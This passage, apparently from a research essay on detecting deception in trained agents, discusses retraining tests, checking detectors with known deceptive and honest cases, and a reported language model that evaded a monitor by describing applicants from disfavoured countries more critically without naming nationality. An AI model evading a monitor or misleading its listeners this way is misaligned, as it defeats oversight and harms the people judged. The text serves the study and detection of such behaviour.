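**Retraining with a blind listener.** The experimenter retrains the sender from scratch with a listener that cannot see the signal. This keeps a side effect of the behaviour from being mistaken for the reason for it. The hider, the misdirector and the mixer would all learn to step towards the prize, because each would then earn 0.7 per round. The coin collector would still step left. A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show deception, because an honest sender would also stop signalling to a listener that couldn't see the signal. Sahbane and colleagues likewise note that their remedy, training a sender without any influence on the listener, also stops it from learning to teach, persuade or coordinate. The belief measurements are needed to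 show whether the original signal led the listener towards or away from the truth.

Retraining can also clear an agent that had two reasons for misleading. Suppose a runner trains against the naive guard, and a coin worth 0.3 always lies on the side away from the prize. Stepping away earns it 1.3, of which 1 comes from the guard's mistake. Retrained against a blind guard, it would still step away, because the coin is worth more than the 0.2 for honesty. The intention test would clear it too, because stepping away would earn 1.3 and an honest step 1.2 even if the guard were certain to go to the wrong door. The experimenter should therefore also retrain it without the coin against a guard that can see. It would still step away, which shows that the guard's mistakes alone were enough to teach the habit.

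Finally, the experimenter checks that the test detects deception by applying it to known positives, agents that were rewarded for misleading. For example, a runner could receive the bonus −ln ρ from the hidden-role game, which would add 1.61 to its reward for a false step and subtract 0.59 for an honest one. For this runner, the retraining step has to remove the bonus instead of blinding the guard.

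A test of a deception detector needs suitable honest cases as well as known deceptive ones. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activity of their deceptive models, using only rounds in which the model had promised to cooperate. It perfectly separated the promises the model meant to break from those it meant to keep, although the model meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261. But the classifier used activity from the moment the model declared its next move, so it may have detected only whether the model was about to defect. A better check would include models that openly announce a defection and then defect. If the classifier flagged these too, that would suggest it was detecting defection rather than deception.

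The positive examples must also match the kind of deception the experimenter is looking for, whether a learned habit or a plan based on what the listener believes. The red agents in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* are known examples of only the learned habit, because after training the researchers discarded the part of the network that estimated other agents' beliefs.

Smith and colleagues describe a language model for which this difference matters. It learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. Retraining it without the monitor could show whether it learned this wording because of the monitor, but not whether it plans to evade the monitor each time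 it writes a summary or has only acquired a habit of criticising certain applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was. An experimenter could test this by telling the trained model that nobody is monitoring the summaries and seeing whether it starts to mention nationality openly.
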